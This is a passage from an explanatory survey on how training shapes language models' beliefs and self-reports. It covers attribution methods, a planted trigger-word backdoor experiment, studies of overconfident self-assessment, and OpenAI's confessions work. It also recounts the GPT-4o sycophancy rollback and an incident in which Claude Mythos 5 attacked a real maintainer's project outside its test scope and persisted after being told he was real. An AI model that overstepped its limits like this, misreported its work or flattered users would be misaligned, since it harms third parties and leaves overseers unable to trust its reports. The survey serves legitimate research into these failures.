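Goodfire's harmful pairs gave a similar result. Reversing the labels on the top 30,000 pairs reduced the harmful behaviour by 78%, compared with 63% for removing them, but slightly lowered maths performance. Removing the pairs only takes away pressure towards compliance, whereas reversing them also adds pressure against it. Neither experiment measured what the models represented as true, so we can explain why the models' answers changed but can't tell whether any belief changed.

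### When the model writes its own examples

In reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own training examples, the reward determines how training uses each one. Leaving aside some technical terms, the gradient for a response is the gradient for imitating it, multiplied by its advantage, A, which measures how far its reward exceeded what was expected. The influence score becomes

I(z, q) = A(z) × ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

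where L(z) is the loss for imitating the response. Suppose the coding assistant itself writes "this definitely works", the text of example A above. With an advantage of 1, the response scores 5, as before. With an advantage of −1, the same text scores −5 and makes the answer "95%" less likely. A high score therefore combines the effect of the words with the effect of the reward, and can't show how much is due to either.

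Scores of this kind can be useful during training. Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, compared the gradient of each sampled response with the gradient for a set of solutions that people preferred. They discarded responses whose gradients pointed away from the preferred one and gave more weight to those whose gradients matched it best. On grade-school maths problems, this raised exact-match accuracy by 6 to 13 percentage points in five models, compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. The result shows that the scores carry some information about which responses help, but not that they can identify the source of a particular error.

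Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested attribution methods for reinforcement learning with a set of tools called BehaviorTrace. The study trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to reply with the nonsense word "QZXBT" when a prompt contained another nonsense word, "frobnitz". A short supervised warm-up on ten examples introduced the link. GRPO then ran for 1,000 steps, and during the first 200, a random half of the responses could receive a large bonus if they contained "QZXBT". The responses that received the bonus were responsible for the behaviour, so a good attribution method should find them.

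Nautiyal repeated the experiment with three random seeds. For the rows on training steps, each method ranked all the responses by the gradient of the step they came from. The figure is the share of top-ranked responses that were guilty. The rows on single responses give the probability that a method ranked a response with the planted word above one without it, after correcting for fluency.

| | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
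|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with the planted word after training | 100% | 40% | 70% |
| Training steps: gradient size alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Training steps: best targeted method | 0.404 | 0.392 | 0.421 |
| Training steps: chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |
| Single responses: gradient direction | 0.486 | 0.624 | 0.629 |
| Single responses: gradient size | 0.726 | 0.524 | 0.737 |
| Single responses: chance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

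The targeted methods did more than four times as well as chance at finding the responsible training steps. But ranking steps by gradient size, without any information about the planted word, reached 4.2 to 4.5 times chance and beat the best targeted method on two of the three seeds. The targeted methods had found the steps in which the model learned something, regardless of what it learned. Steps with responsible responses tended to have large gradients because GRPO learns only from groups whose rewards differ, and the bonus made them differ.

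Results for single responses were unstable. Gradient direction beat chance on seeds 1 and 2 but not 0, and gradient size did so on seeds 0 and 2 but not 1. Sampling new responses from the same seed-1 checkpoint lowered the score for direction from 0.624 to 0.526, which is not clearly above chance. Before the correction for fluency, ranking responses by how probable the model found them worked at least as well as any gradient method. By then the model included the planted word in more than 80% of its responses, so a response without it was unusual.

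Retraining gave a much clearer result. Removing the rewarded responses and training again lowered the share of replies with the planted word by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points on the three seeds. Removing the same number of other responses at random changed nothing. These runs used an earlier, closely matched setup in which the bonus applied throughout training, and they predate some of the study's checks. On seed 0, about 65% of replies still contained the word after the removal because the warm-up had already taught the link, and the rewarded responses had added the other 35 points.

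Even this retraining doesn't separate the effects of the text and the reward, since removing a response also removes its bonus. Keeping the responses and cancelling the bonus, as in the reward experiments, would have separated them. The planted word was also unusually easy to trace, because a text search would find every response that contained it. A false belief about the quality of code might instead come from thousands of differently worded responses.

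The one consistent signal Nautiyal found was the gradient of the planted word alone, which pointed in the expected direction on all three seeds. In a long response, a few important words contribute little to the total gradient, so scoring short passages may work better than scoring whole responses. It is unknown whether that would help with something as diffuse as sycophancy.

### Estimating the effect of a whole stage

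When no particular example is responsible, a developer can still estimate the effect of a whole training stage. Zhang and colleagues do this by adding up the effects of single updates, using a record of the original run. For each update, they take the change it made to the parameters, calculate how later training would have amplified or reduced that change, and multiply the result by the gradient of the model's behaviour, γ. The slow part of the calculation is the same for every output, so developers can reuse it.

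The researchers also prove a limit on the error. For a stage S in a run of K steps, the true effect τ and the estimate τ̂ satisfy

|τ − τ̂| ≤ (C × D² / 2) × exp(2ηΛ(K − s)),

where D is the total size of the changes made during the stage, η is the highest learning rate, Λ measures how unstable the training is, s is the step at which the stage began, and C is a constant that depends on the loss and on γ. The bound grows with the square of the stage's size and exponentially with the number of steps that remain after the stage begins. It is tightest for a short stage at the end of training, such as a brief round of RLVR, and loosest for pretraining.

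Zhang and colleagues compared their estimates with the results of actually retraining the models without one of three stages. For a language model that classified toxic comments, the correlations were between 0.86 and 0.98. For a model that judged hair colour in photographs, they rose from 0.55 for the first stage to 0.84 for the last, as expected from the bound. For chest X-rays, the last stage had the lowest correlation, 0.74. These are good results for a method that avoids retraining, but all three models were classifiers, and the method may require too much computation for large assistants.

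The formula also has to match the algorithm that trained the model. Zhang and colleagues derived theirs for stochastic gradient descent with momentum, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, which adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured how much this mismatch matters for single examples. They fine-tuned a Llama model with one billion parameters and compared each example's estimated influence with the effect of leaving it out of its update. At the lowest learning rate, the rank correlation was 0.33 for a formula based on plain gradient descent and 0.67 for one based on AdamW. At the highest, the correlations were 0.16 and 0.28. As in Zhang and colleagues' bound, errors grew with the learning rate and the number of training steps remaining.

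To estimate what the model would have done without one training stage, the method removes that stage's updates but keeps the data from later stages unchanged. This is reasonable if people collected that data in advance, but in RLVR the model writes it. If the coding assistant had skipped preference training, it would have written different answers during RLVR and earned different rewards. The recorded answers would still include the confident ones that preference training had taught it to write, so some of that stage's effect would remain in the estimate even with a better formula.

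## Comparing what models say about themselves with what they do

Attribution methods need the training data and the model's gradients, which companies rarely share. Anyone who can query a model can run a simpler test. They ask the model about its own abilities or habits, measure these independently, and check whether its answers are more favorable than the measurements. This tests the model's self-beliefs, meaning what it holds to be true about its own abilities, habits or states. If a reward for sounding capable has changed these beliefs, the model should describe itself as better than it is.

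A model's stated confidence in its work can be wrong on average, and it can fail to distinguish good work from bad. Suppose the coding assistant reports 95% confidence in every fix, but only 60% of its fixes work. Its average confidence is 35 points too high, and its figures don't help anyone pick out the bad fixes. If it reported 99% for the fixes that work and 89% for the others, the average would be just as inflated, but every working fix would rank above every failed one. A reward for sounding sure should mainly raise the average, whereas an assistant that can't judge its own work will rank its fixes incorrectly.

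### Abilities

A model's claims about its abilities are the easiest to start with because researchers can check them against its performance. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 Python tasks before they attempted it. Every Llama, GPT and Claude model tested predicted more successes than it achieved. Most gave modestly higher probabilities to tasks they could solve than to tasks they couldn't. Overconfidence fell steadily with general capability among Claude models, but not among Llama or GPT models.

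In a second experiment, models decided whether to accept contracts for such tasks. A success earned $1 and a failure cost $1. Each model saw nine contracts in a row, could solve about half of them, and learned the result of each one it accepted. Even at the ninth contract, every model still predicted that it would succeed more than half the time. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept only about half of the contracts, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed its acceptance rate.

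Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated. This suggests that the models believed their own figures, but it doesn't rule out a misreport, because the researchers estimated each model's risk aversion from the same decisions. Suppose a model states 80% whenever it expects a 50% chance of success, and accepts any contract to win or lose $1 on which it expects to break even. It will accept only contracts for which it states 80% or more. Someone who trusted those figures would conclude that it weighs a $1 loss four times as heavily as a $1 gain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's acceptance rate fell much more than its stated confidence, which the researchers attribute to risk aversion, but a model that overstated its confidence would behave in the same way.

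The gap can be much larger on longer tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents 100 tasks that required substantial changes to real software projects. A second agent, running on the same model, read the work at several points and estimated the first agent's chance of success. The second agent could explore the code but couldn't run the tests.

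| Model | Actual success | Estimate a quarter of the way through | Estimate three quarters through | Estimate for the finished patch | Ordering of finished patches (chance is 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 67% | 77% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 47% | 73% | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 17% | 61% | 0.55 |

The last column is the probability that a working patch received a higher estimate than a failed one. Gemini 3 Pro predicted that 77% of its finished patches were correct, but only 22% were, and its estimates barely distinguished the correct patches from the incorrect ones.

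Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate over the same 100 tasks went from 58% in the first column to 17% and then to 61%. A consistent forecaster's average should stay about the same, because new information should raise its estimate on some tasks and lower it on others. The wording of the prompts probably explains part of the change, since the one used during the task asked about signs of confusion and the final one asked how likely the patch was to be correct. It would be a mistake to treat 61% as the model's settled belief about its work.

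Another prompt told the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate. This lowered GPT's estimates by 11 points for working patches and 12 points for failed ones, so GPT became less confident without becoming better at recognising failures. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more for failed patches than for working ones, as they should, but the samples were too small to establish the difference.

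Kaddour and colleagues also checked whether models favour their own work. GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than those of other companies' models, whereas Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. GPT's patches did succeed more often, so both models' ratings may have been partly accurate. The judges were also overconfident about other models' patches, so a reward for self-praise can't fully explain their overconfidence.

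Newer agents can overrate or underrate their own work. *AgentTime*, by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), includes a preliminary study in which agents recreated programs from their compiled versions and documentation, then scored the results from 0 to 100 without seeing the hidden tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol consistently overrated its work, giving several programs scores in the mid-90s when their real scores were below 50%. Anthropic's Opus 5 usually underrated its work, typically by more than 10 points.

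Better programs could account for most of the change in self-rating from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, even if the models' habits of self-scoring stayed the same. The change therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic trained Opus 5 to be modest. Programs by Opus 4.8, the earlier model, scored 65.1% on average, and it overrated them by about 20 points. Opus 5's programs averaged 96.8%, which left it almost no room to overrate them. If both models had given every program 85%, Opus 4.8 would have overrated its work by about 20 points and Opus 5 would have underrated its work by about 12. This comparison is rough, because the researchers asked the two models for their scores in different ways and neither model's scores were quite that uniform.

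In the main part of their study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents how long a task would take and then timed them. Sol's forecasts were too long 83% of the time and, on average, about three times the actual duration. This error makes the agent look slow, so a reward for appearing capable is unlikely to have caused it.

### Habits

To check what a model says about its habits, such as giving in to objections or lying under pressure, researchers have to measure how often it does these things. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, did this for 12 model versions on nine tests. In the sycophancy test, they measured for each exam subject how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. They then asked the model to predict its rate in each subject and correlated the predictions with the measurements.

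When the models had only a description of the situation, the average correlation was 0.04. Showing them the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. The table compares that result with three predictions that didn't depend on the model's knowledge of itself.

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answers about itself | 0.24 |
| The model's answers about "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 |
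| Other models' answers about themselves, averaged | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

The average of other models' self-descriptions predicted a model's behaviour better than its own self-description did. Some of this advantage comes from averaging, which cancels out errors in individual answers. Blandfort and Pawar also compared each model's answers with every model's behaviour, one at a time. In this fairer comparison, the answers correlated on average at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with another model's, so there was still almost no sign of self-knowledge.

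The models had individual habits they could have reported. In the tests of whether agents break policies, up to 97% of the reliably measured variation was specific to the model. Behavior in those tests was also the hardest to predict, because the model saw only the opening of a long interaction. But models also predicted their own behavior poorly on simpler tests, and frontier models were not detectably better at it than small ones.

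Questionnaires give a similar result. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questions about habits of AI assistants, such as adding unnecessary disclaimers, and asked each model every question 30 times. Contreras grouped the answers into five traits, and 151 people rated the same traits in samples of the models' writing. Across models, the average correlation between self-descriptions and human ratings was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Human ratings correlated at 0.51 with ratings by AI judges, so the models did differ in ways observers could recognise.

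Wordiness was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40 between self-descriptions and human ratings. For caution, the trait that people rated most reliably, the correlation was −0.14. These correlations compare how self-descriptions and human ratings rank the models, so they can't show whether the self-descriptions are too favorable on average.

In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found that the models they tested often said they favoured thinking before acting, but then recommended the impulsive option when a user described a dilemma.

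### A generic picture of AI

Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models share a picture of how AI assistants behave, which they learned from text about assistants. They argue that neither pretraining nor preference training rewards a model for keeping track of its own tendencies. A model asked about itself may therefore describe a typical assistant.

This weakens any diagnosis of reward pressure that relies on a model describing its performance as better than it is. If the training data describes AI coding tools as reliable, the coding assistant could say 95% even if no reward favoured that figure. It would have inherited the error from the data, but the gap between its claim and its performance would look the same as one produced by a reward.

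Asking the model about AI agents in general allows us to split the gap into two parts. If s is what the model says about itself, g is what it says about AI agents in general, and b is its measured behaviour, then

s − b = (g − b) + (s − g).

Suppose the assistant says that 95% of its own fixes work and that 85% of a typical AI agent's fixes work, but only 60% of its own actually do. Of the 35 points by which it overestimates itself, 25 come from its general picture of AI and only 10 come from the question being about itself.

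Blandfort and Pawar found that on six tests where a high rate was harmful, models rated themselves 0.15 lower than AI agents in general, on a scale from 0 to 1. On a test of ability, where a high rate was desirable, they rated themselves higher than the generic agent. There was no shift on a test where neither a high nor a low rate was better. The bias is therefore flattering, although the researchers added this analysis after seeing the test results.

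Either a reward or the training text might have caused that bias. People often describe themselves favourably, and a model that imitates first-person writing could learn to do the same. The researchers didn't test base models, so they can't say whether the bias existed before post-training. They also acknowledge that their experiments can't fully distinguish ignorance from strategic misreporting.

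In the questionnaire study, each model described itself in nearly the same way in repeated tests, but the descriptions differed between models, so a single shared picture doesn't explain all the results. Contreras suggests that post-training gives a model a coherent way of presenting itself without making its behaviour match, but didn't test this. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) offers some support, reporting that alignment training made models' self-reported personality traits more stable, but that the traits still didn't reliably predict behaviour. Assigning a model a persona also changed its self-reports much more consistently than its actions. Training can evidently shape self-descriptions directly, but it could do so through example answers as easily as through a reward.

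Using another AI model to check the self-reports may not help if it shares the beliefs behind them. On a trait that Contreras calls responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with AI judges' ratings and 0.18 with people's ratings. Differences in length and formatting didn't explain the agreement with the AI judges. This was one of five traits and the difference was barely significant, so the result is a reason to include human ratings but doesn't prove that AI judges are biased.

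### Self-reports before and after training

Most of these studies tested finished models, so they can't show when a gap arose. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (Agarwal, 2026) compared self-reports before and after training. It trained Llama-3.1-8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. One version learned by SFT on 900 recipes in which a program had replaced these ingredients. Another learned by GRPO, with a reward for leaving them out. The training prompts never mentioned a rule.

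| | Before training | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids all five ingredients when asked what it would use | 4.0% | 89.7% | 91.7% |
| Banned ingredients it says it would avoid (out of 5) | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Names a banned ingredient when asked what a chef would use | 93.0% | 35.7% | 13.7% |

Training taught the model to follow the rule, but the model became less likely to state it. The comparison uses one starting model and three seeds for each method, so training almost certainly caused both changes. This is better evidence about the effect of training than a gap between what a finished model says and what it does.

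After training, the models stopped naming the ingredients when asked about themselves, but this is weaker evidence of a false self-belief because they also stopped when asked about a professional chef. They seem to have learned to avoid certain words, whoever the question was about. The GRPO reward penalised those words in any recipe, and the model trained with it named the ingredients least. Researchers who asked the models only about themselves would have missed this explanation.

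Before training, the model had no rule to report, so when it named one of the five ingredients as something it would avoid, it wasn't describing a learned constraint. The fall in reporting therefore matters less than the score staying near zero after training, when accurate self-reporting would have raised it. Even adding 20 training examples that stated the rule in full left the score at 0.16.

Agarwal argues that the model could still access its constraint, because its answers about which ingredients it would personally use predicted its recipes with 87.8% accuracy. But Agarwal reports in the same analysis that the model avoided garlic in only 19% of dishes, which can't be true of a model that avoids all five ingredients in about 90% of dishes. The 87.8% may describe the untrained model, or the paper may contain a mistake, so the figure isn't good evidence about what survived training.

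Other training has changed models' self-reports along with their behaviour. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) tested models that had become broadly misaligned through fine-tuning. The models rated themselves as more harmful when misaligned than they did before fine-tuning or after realignment. A fixed picture of AI assistants can't explain that change. The models may have been somewhat aware of their behaviour, or claiming to be harmful may just be something a misaligned model says.

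A model may also have learned a habit that it doesn't report when asked. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) studied versions of Qwen3-14B with seven hidden behaviours, such as switching to French after a rare marker in the prompt. They trained a small set of added weights for each version, and with these weights the model described its hidden behaviour in all seven cases. An older method, which used one set of weights for every model, failed completely in some cases, and more than 95% of its reports in those cases described behaviours the model didn't have. Training a model to report on itself can therefore uncover a hidden habit, but it can also produce confident false reports.

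### When nobody knows the truth

Researchers have no measurement to compare with a model's reports about its inner experience. In *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, DeTure (2026) analysed 4,595 conversations with 115 models. Each model chose a creative writing prompt for its own enjoyment, responded to it, and then answered questions about what the activity had been like. Models denied having preferences in 11.4% of responses at the first step, and denied having the kind of experience they were asked about in 18.0% of responses at the last.

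The results varied greatly by developer. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models gave denials in 82% to 95% of conversations at both steps, while Meta's Llama models almost never did. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave them in 5% of conversations at the first step and 85% at the last. DeTure argues that companies train models to misrepresent their own states, and that this could make the models' other self-reports less trustworthy.

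The differences between developers are some evidence that training influences what models say about themselves, but the study didn't compare any model with its own base version. OLMo 2 denied having preferences or experience about as often as the Qwen models did, and its checkpoints are public, so researchers could make that comparison for it.

Even if that comparison showed that training caused the denials, it wouldn't show that they were false. In the formula for the gap, we would know s but not b. If these models have no experiences, the denials are true and the Llama models are making false statements, perhaps because they imitate human writers. If the models do have experiences, the denials are the false statements. DeTure acknowledges that the benchmark measures whether self-reports are coherent, not whether they are accurate.

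The evidence of incoherence is also open to interpretation. Models that denied having preferences often chose prompts about thresholds, archives and things that had been erased, which the paper interprets as disguised references to consciousness. But these are common themes in fiction, and a model could produce them just because someone asked it for an imaginative prompt. Claims about preferences are easier to test than claims about experience. Researchers could check whether a model that denies having preferences keeps making the same choices when the order and wording of the options change. Consistent choices would be evidence against the denial, at least if "preference" means a stable tendency to choose one thing over another.

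### Rewarding a separate report

*How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an early test of confessions with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. In each confession, the model lists the instructions, reports whether its main answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. The usual reward may discourage a model from admitting mistakes, so OpenAI rewards confessions separately.

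In one example, the user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model noted in its reasoning that the counts might not be exact, but still wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence as though it had met the requirement. In its confession, it admitted that it hadn't. This looks like a misreport, since the model had doubts when it made the claim and corrected it once a different reward applied.

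OpenAI also trained the model with a weak judge that it could fool. The judge gave the main answers higher scores as their true accuracy fell. The confessions became more accurate, even though the same judge scored them, and the model eventually admitted nearly all of its violations. A reward can therefore make a model's answers less truthful without removing its ability to report what it did.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the rate of unconfessed violations was 4.4%. By OpenAI's definition, this appears to be the share of all responses in which the model broke an instruction and didn't admit it. The share of violations that the model didn't admit would be higher. For example, if it broke instructions in 22% of responses, it would have failed to admit one violation in five.

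OpenAI reports that almost all the misses came from genuine confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. Ignorance would explain such misses, but so would a false belief induced by training, because the model would repeat that belief in an honest confession.

The confession reward may not correct such a belief either. The judge scores how well the evidence supports the model's account, so nobody needs to know whether the model followed its instructions. OpenAI expects this to favour honesty because a true account is usually easier to support than an invented one. That is plausible for word counts, which the judge can check in the text, but less plausible for a claim about how often the model's fixes work, since a single conversation contains little evidence about that.

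### Connecting the gap to a reward

A gap between a model's flattering description of itself and its actual behaviour would be much stronger evidence of reward pressure if the gap appeared only after the suspected training, was in the direction the reward favoured, and was larger for the model itself than for other models. None of the studies of finished models establishes all three.

To check the timing and the comparison with other models together, researchers can measure four gaps. Let G be the difference between what a model says about a success rate and the rate they measure. As before, θ is the finished model and θ′ is the same model trained without the suspected reward. The part of the effect that is specific to the model itself is

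D = [G_self(θ) − G_self(θ′)] − [G_other(θ) − G_other(θ′)],

where G_other is the gap in the model's statements about a different model. Suppose the coding assistant's fixes work 60% of the time with or without the reward, and so do another agent's. Without the reward, the assistant says 60% about both. With the reward, it says 95% about itself and 75% about the other agent. The reward has raised the gap by 35 points for the assistant and by 15 for the other agent, so D is 20 points.

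The same comparison would have been useful in the recipe study, where the change after training also affected the model's answers about chefs. But a reward can also change a model's view of other agents, so a D of zero wouldn't rule out the reward as the cause. When Wu and colleagues trained models on first-person reactions, the models' judgments about two fictional people changed about as much as their judgments about themselves.

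The direction of the gap is harder to interpret when nobody outside the company knows what the reward favoured. The explanation that "models like to look good" is too vague, because it would fit almost any flattering error. A more convincing experiment would change the reward and test whether the gap changed with it. In experiments by Damani and colleagues, a reward for accurate confidence nearly eliminated the overconfidence that remained after ordinary reinforcement learning. Measuring self-descriptions that the reward shouldn't affect, such as forecasts of how long a task will take, would also help. If those shifted just as much, something broader than the reward would be a better explanation.

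Even if all three conditions were met, the model might not believe what it said. A version of the contract experiment could help, provided the researchers first measured the model's attitude to risk using bets with known odds, such as coin tosses. They could then offer the coding assistant bets on its own fixes. If it says it is 95% confident in a fix but turns down bets that would be worth taking at 80%, it is probably misreporting its confidence. If it takes the bets and loses money on them, it more likely believes the false figure.

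## Investigations of errors in frontier and deployed systems

Researchers can offer a model bets on its own answers using only the finished model, but for the largest systems, only the developer can inspect or rerun the training. Evidence about errors that nobody planted therefore comes mostly from developers' own accounts and from outsiders who vary the information they give the model.

### The GPT-4o rollback

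On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Four days later OpenAI began restoring the previous version.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was fairly firm that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A longer post three days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was more cautious. The update had combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. It had also added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change "may have played a part" in combination. It believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding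 sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift.

A new reward can weaken an old one even if nobody touches the old one. Suppose the total reward is

(1 − w) × P + w × F,

where P is the primary score, F is the user-feedback score and w is the weight on feedback. A candid answer scores 0.6 on both. A flattering answer scores 0.4 on P and 0.9 on F. The candid answer then leads by 0.2 − 0.5w, so training favours it as long as w is below 0.4. If w starts at 0.2, a change that adds 0.15 does no visible harm, but two such changes put the flattering answer ahead. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI didn't publish its weights.) This would fit OpenAI's report that each change had looked beneficial on its own.

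Comparing the update with the version it replaced shows that the update as a whole increased sycophancy, but not how much each change contributed. OpenAI was better placed than any outsider to find this out, because it often tests adjustments separately before combining them. But none of its pre-launch evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy, so the separate tests couldn't show which adjustment had raised it. For three changes, training a model with each of the eight possible combinations and measuring its sycophancy would have answered the question, but the post reports no such runs.

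It is also unclear what the model believed when it agreed with users. OpenAI called the answers "disingenuous", which suggests that the model misreported its beliefs, but OpenAI's longer account doesn't mention measuring what the model treated as true. The shopping assistant that Liang and colleagues trained for immediate user satisfaction makes misreporting plausible. Some of the sycophancy may have predated the update, as it did in many open model lineages.

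### Goblins

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase was larger still with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI then noticed that it was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the assistant. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's output.

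The instructions for the Nerdy personality called for playful language, which could explain the concentration without any effect from a reward. OpenAI therefore compared answers the model had written during reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with other answers to the same task. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers that mentioned these creatures in 76.2% of the datasets.

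This still didn't explain why goblins appeared without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI tracked goblin mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, although the reward applied only when those instructions were present. Some of the model's own answers then became example answers for SFT, so later training could reinforce the habit by imitation. A search of the SFT data for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

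This is good evidence that a reward favoured the words and that the habit spread, but it falls short of an objective ablation. Answers with goblins in them may have been more playful in other ways, and the reward may have responded to that. Replacing "goblin" with a duller word in otherwise identical answers and scoring them again would show whether the reward favoured the word itself. OpenAI removed the reward from later training, but it also filtered creature words out of the data, so a drop in goblins after that wouldn't show which change had worked. GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality.

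The reward affected the models' wording, which doesn't require any change in their beliefs about goblins. A phrase such as "this definitely works" could spread in the same way without changing how reliable a coding assistant believes its fixes are. The habit also spread through SFT data, so a comparison of training stages could attribute the effect of an earlier reward to the example answers. The same risk applied to the SFT data in Yang and colleagues' study of sycophancy.

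### Correcting a belief to see whether it mattered

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model was supposed to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but it tried to attack a real software project whose maintainer was not involved in the test. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

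In its reasoning, the model called the people it was targeting "personas", as though AISI had invented them. AISI had not, but the model's error might have been an honest mistake. In August, AISI's researchers were still unsure how far the model had believed it was in a fictional scenario, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

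One way to find out whether a false belief drove an action is to correct the belief and see whether the action stops. A model that attacks only because it thinks the maintainer is fictional should stop when it learns that he or she is real. If it carries on, the false belief wasn't necessary for the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, applied this test to the incident:

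1. They stopped the original run just before a key step of the attack and had the model summarise its work so far, as agents routinely do on long tasks.
2. They edited the summary to add up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the model was on the real internet.
3. They let the model continue from the edited summary for up to 50 turns. A simulator produced the responses to its actions, so nothing reached the real internet.
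4. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the test.

The last step checks whether the model took in the correction, because a model that missed it might keep attacking for that reason. After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but its attack rate did not fall. Even with all 16 edits, it continued the attack in every observed sample.

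The model might also have ignored the summary while working and consulted it only when asked a question. The next experiment makes this less likely. The researchers added a section to the summary that explicitly told the model not to attack, and it attacked in only 3 of 25 samples. Those three attacks are worrying, but the other 22 samples matter more for the diagnosis because they show that text in the summary could stop the attack, even though information that the target was a real person did not.

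This is strong evidence against the view that the model made an honest mistake that the facts would have corrected. It is weaker evidence about what the model represented during the attack. The replay really was a simulation, and the model could have correctly suspected this and acted on it while still giving the cautious answer to a direct question. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it showed too much awareness of being in a simulation. As with the shopping assistant's quiz, the answer to a separate question also may not reveal the belief the model acts on during the task.

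### Bad reasons that all point one way

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons models gave for treating the maintainer as simulated. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers listed 15 types of justification that they considered clearly invalid, and found them more often in Mythos 5's answers than in any other model's. All 15 favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and the researchers saw no clearly invalid argument that the maintainer was real.

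They interpret this as support for "motivated reasoning", in which a model reaches the conclusion that lets it continue with its task. Careless reasoning alone should produce some errors in the other direction. But a strong prior belief could produce the same one-sided pattern, an objection Tappin and colleagues raise against studies of partisan bias. A model trained on thousands of simulated networks might reasonably start at odds of 9 to 1 that any given network is simulated. If the file is equally likely to appear in a real network and a simulated one, the odds should stay at 9 to 1. The model would be wrong to cite the file as evidence, but its conclusion would still follow from its prior. The edited summaries are better evidence of motivated reasoning than the bad arguments are, because they gave the model reasons to abandon that prior and its behavior still didn't change.

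Other models besides Mythos 5 showed this mismatch. Six of the seven models in this part of the study frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and behavior was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never continued the attack. Its reasoning also showed more awareness that someone might be testing its alignment, which the researchers think may partly explain the improvement. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation.

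Anthropic's assessment, published on the same day as AISI's, describes the model's actions as unsanctioned and beyond the intended scope of the evaluation, which would fit an honest mistake as well as a misreport. A false belief about the setting is easier to explain in an earlier set of incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems after their instructions had wrongly told them that they were in a simulation without internet access. The prompt was an obvious source of that false belief, at least at the outset, but no such statement accounts for the "personas" in AISI's test.

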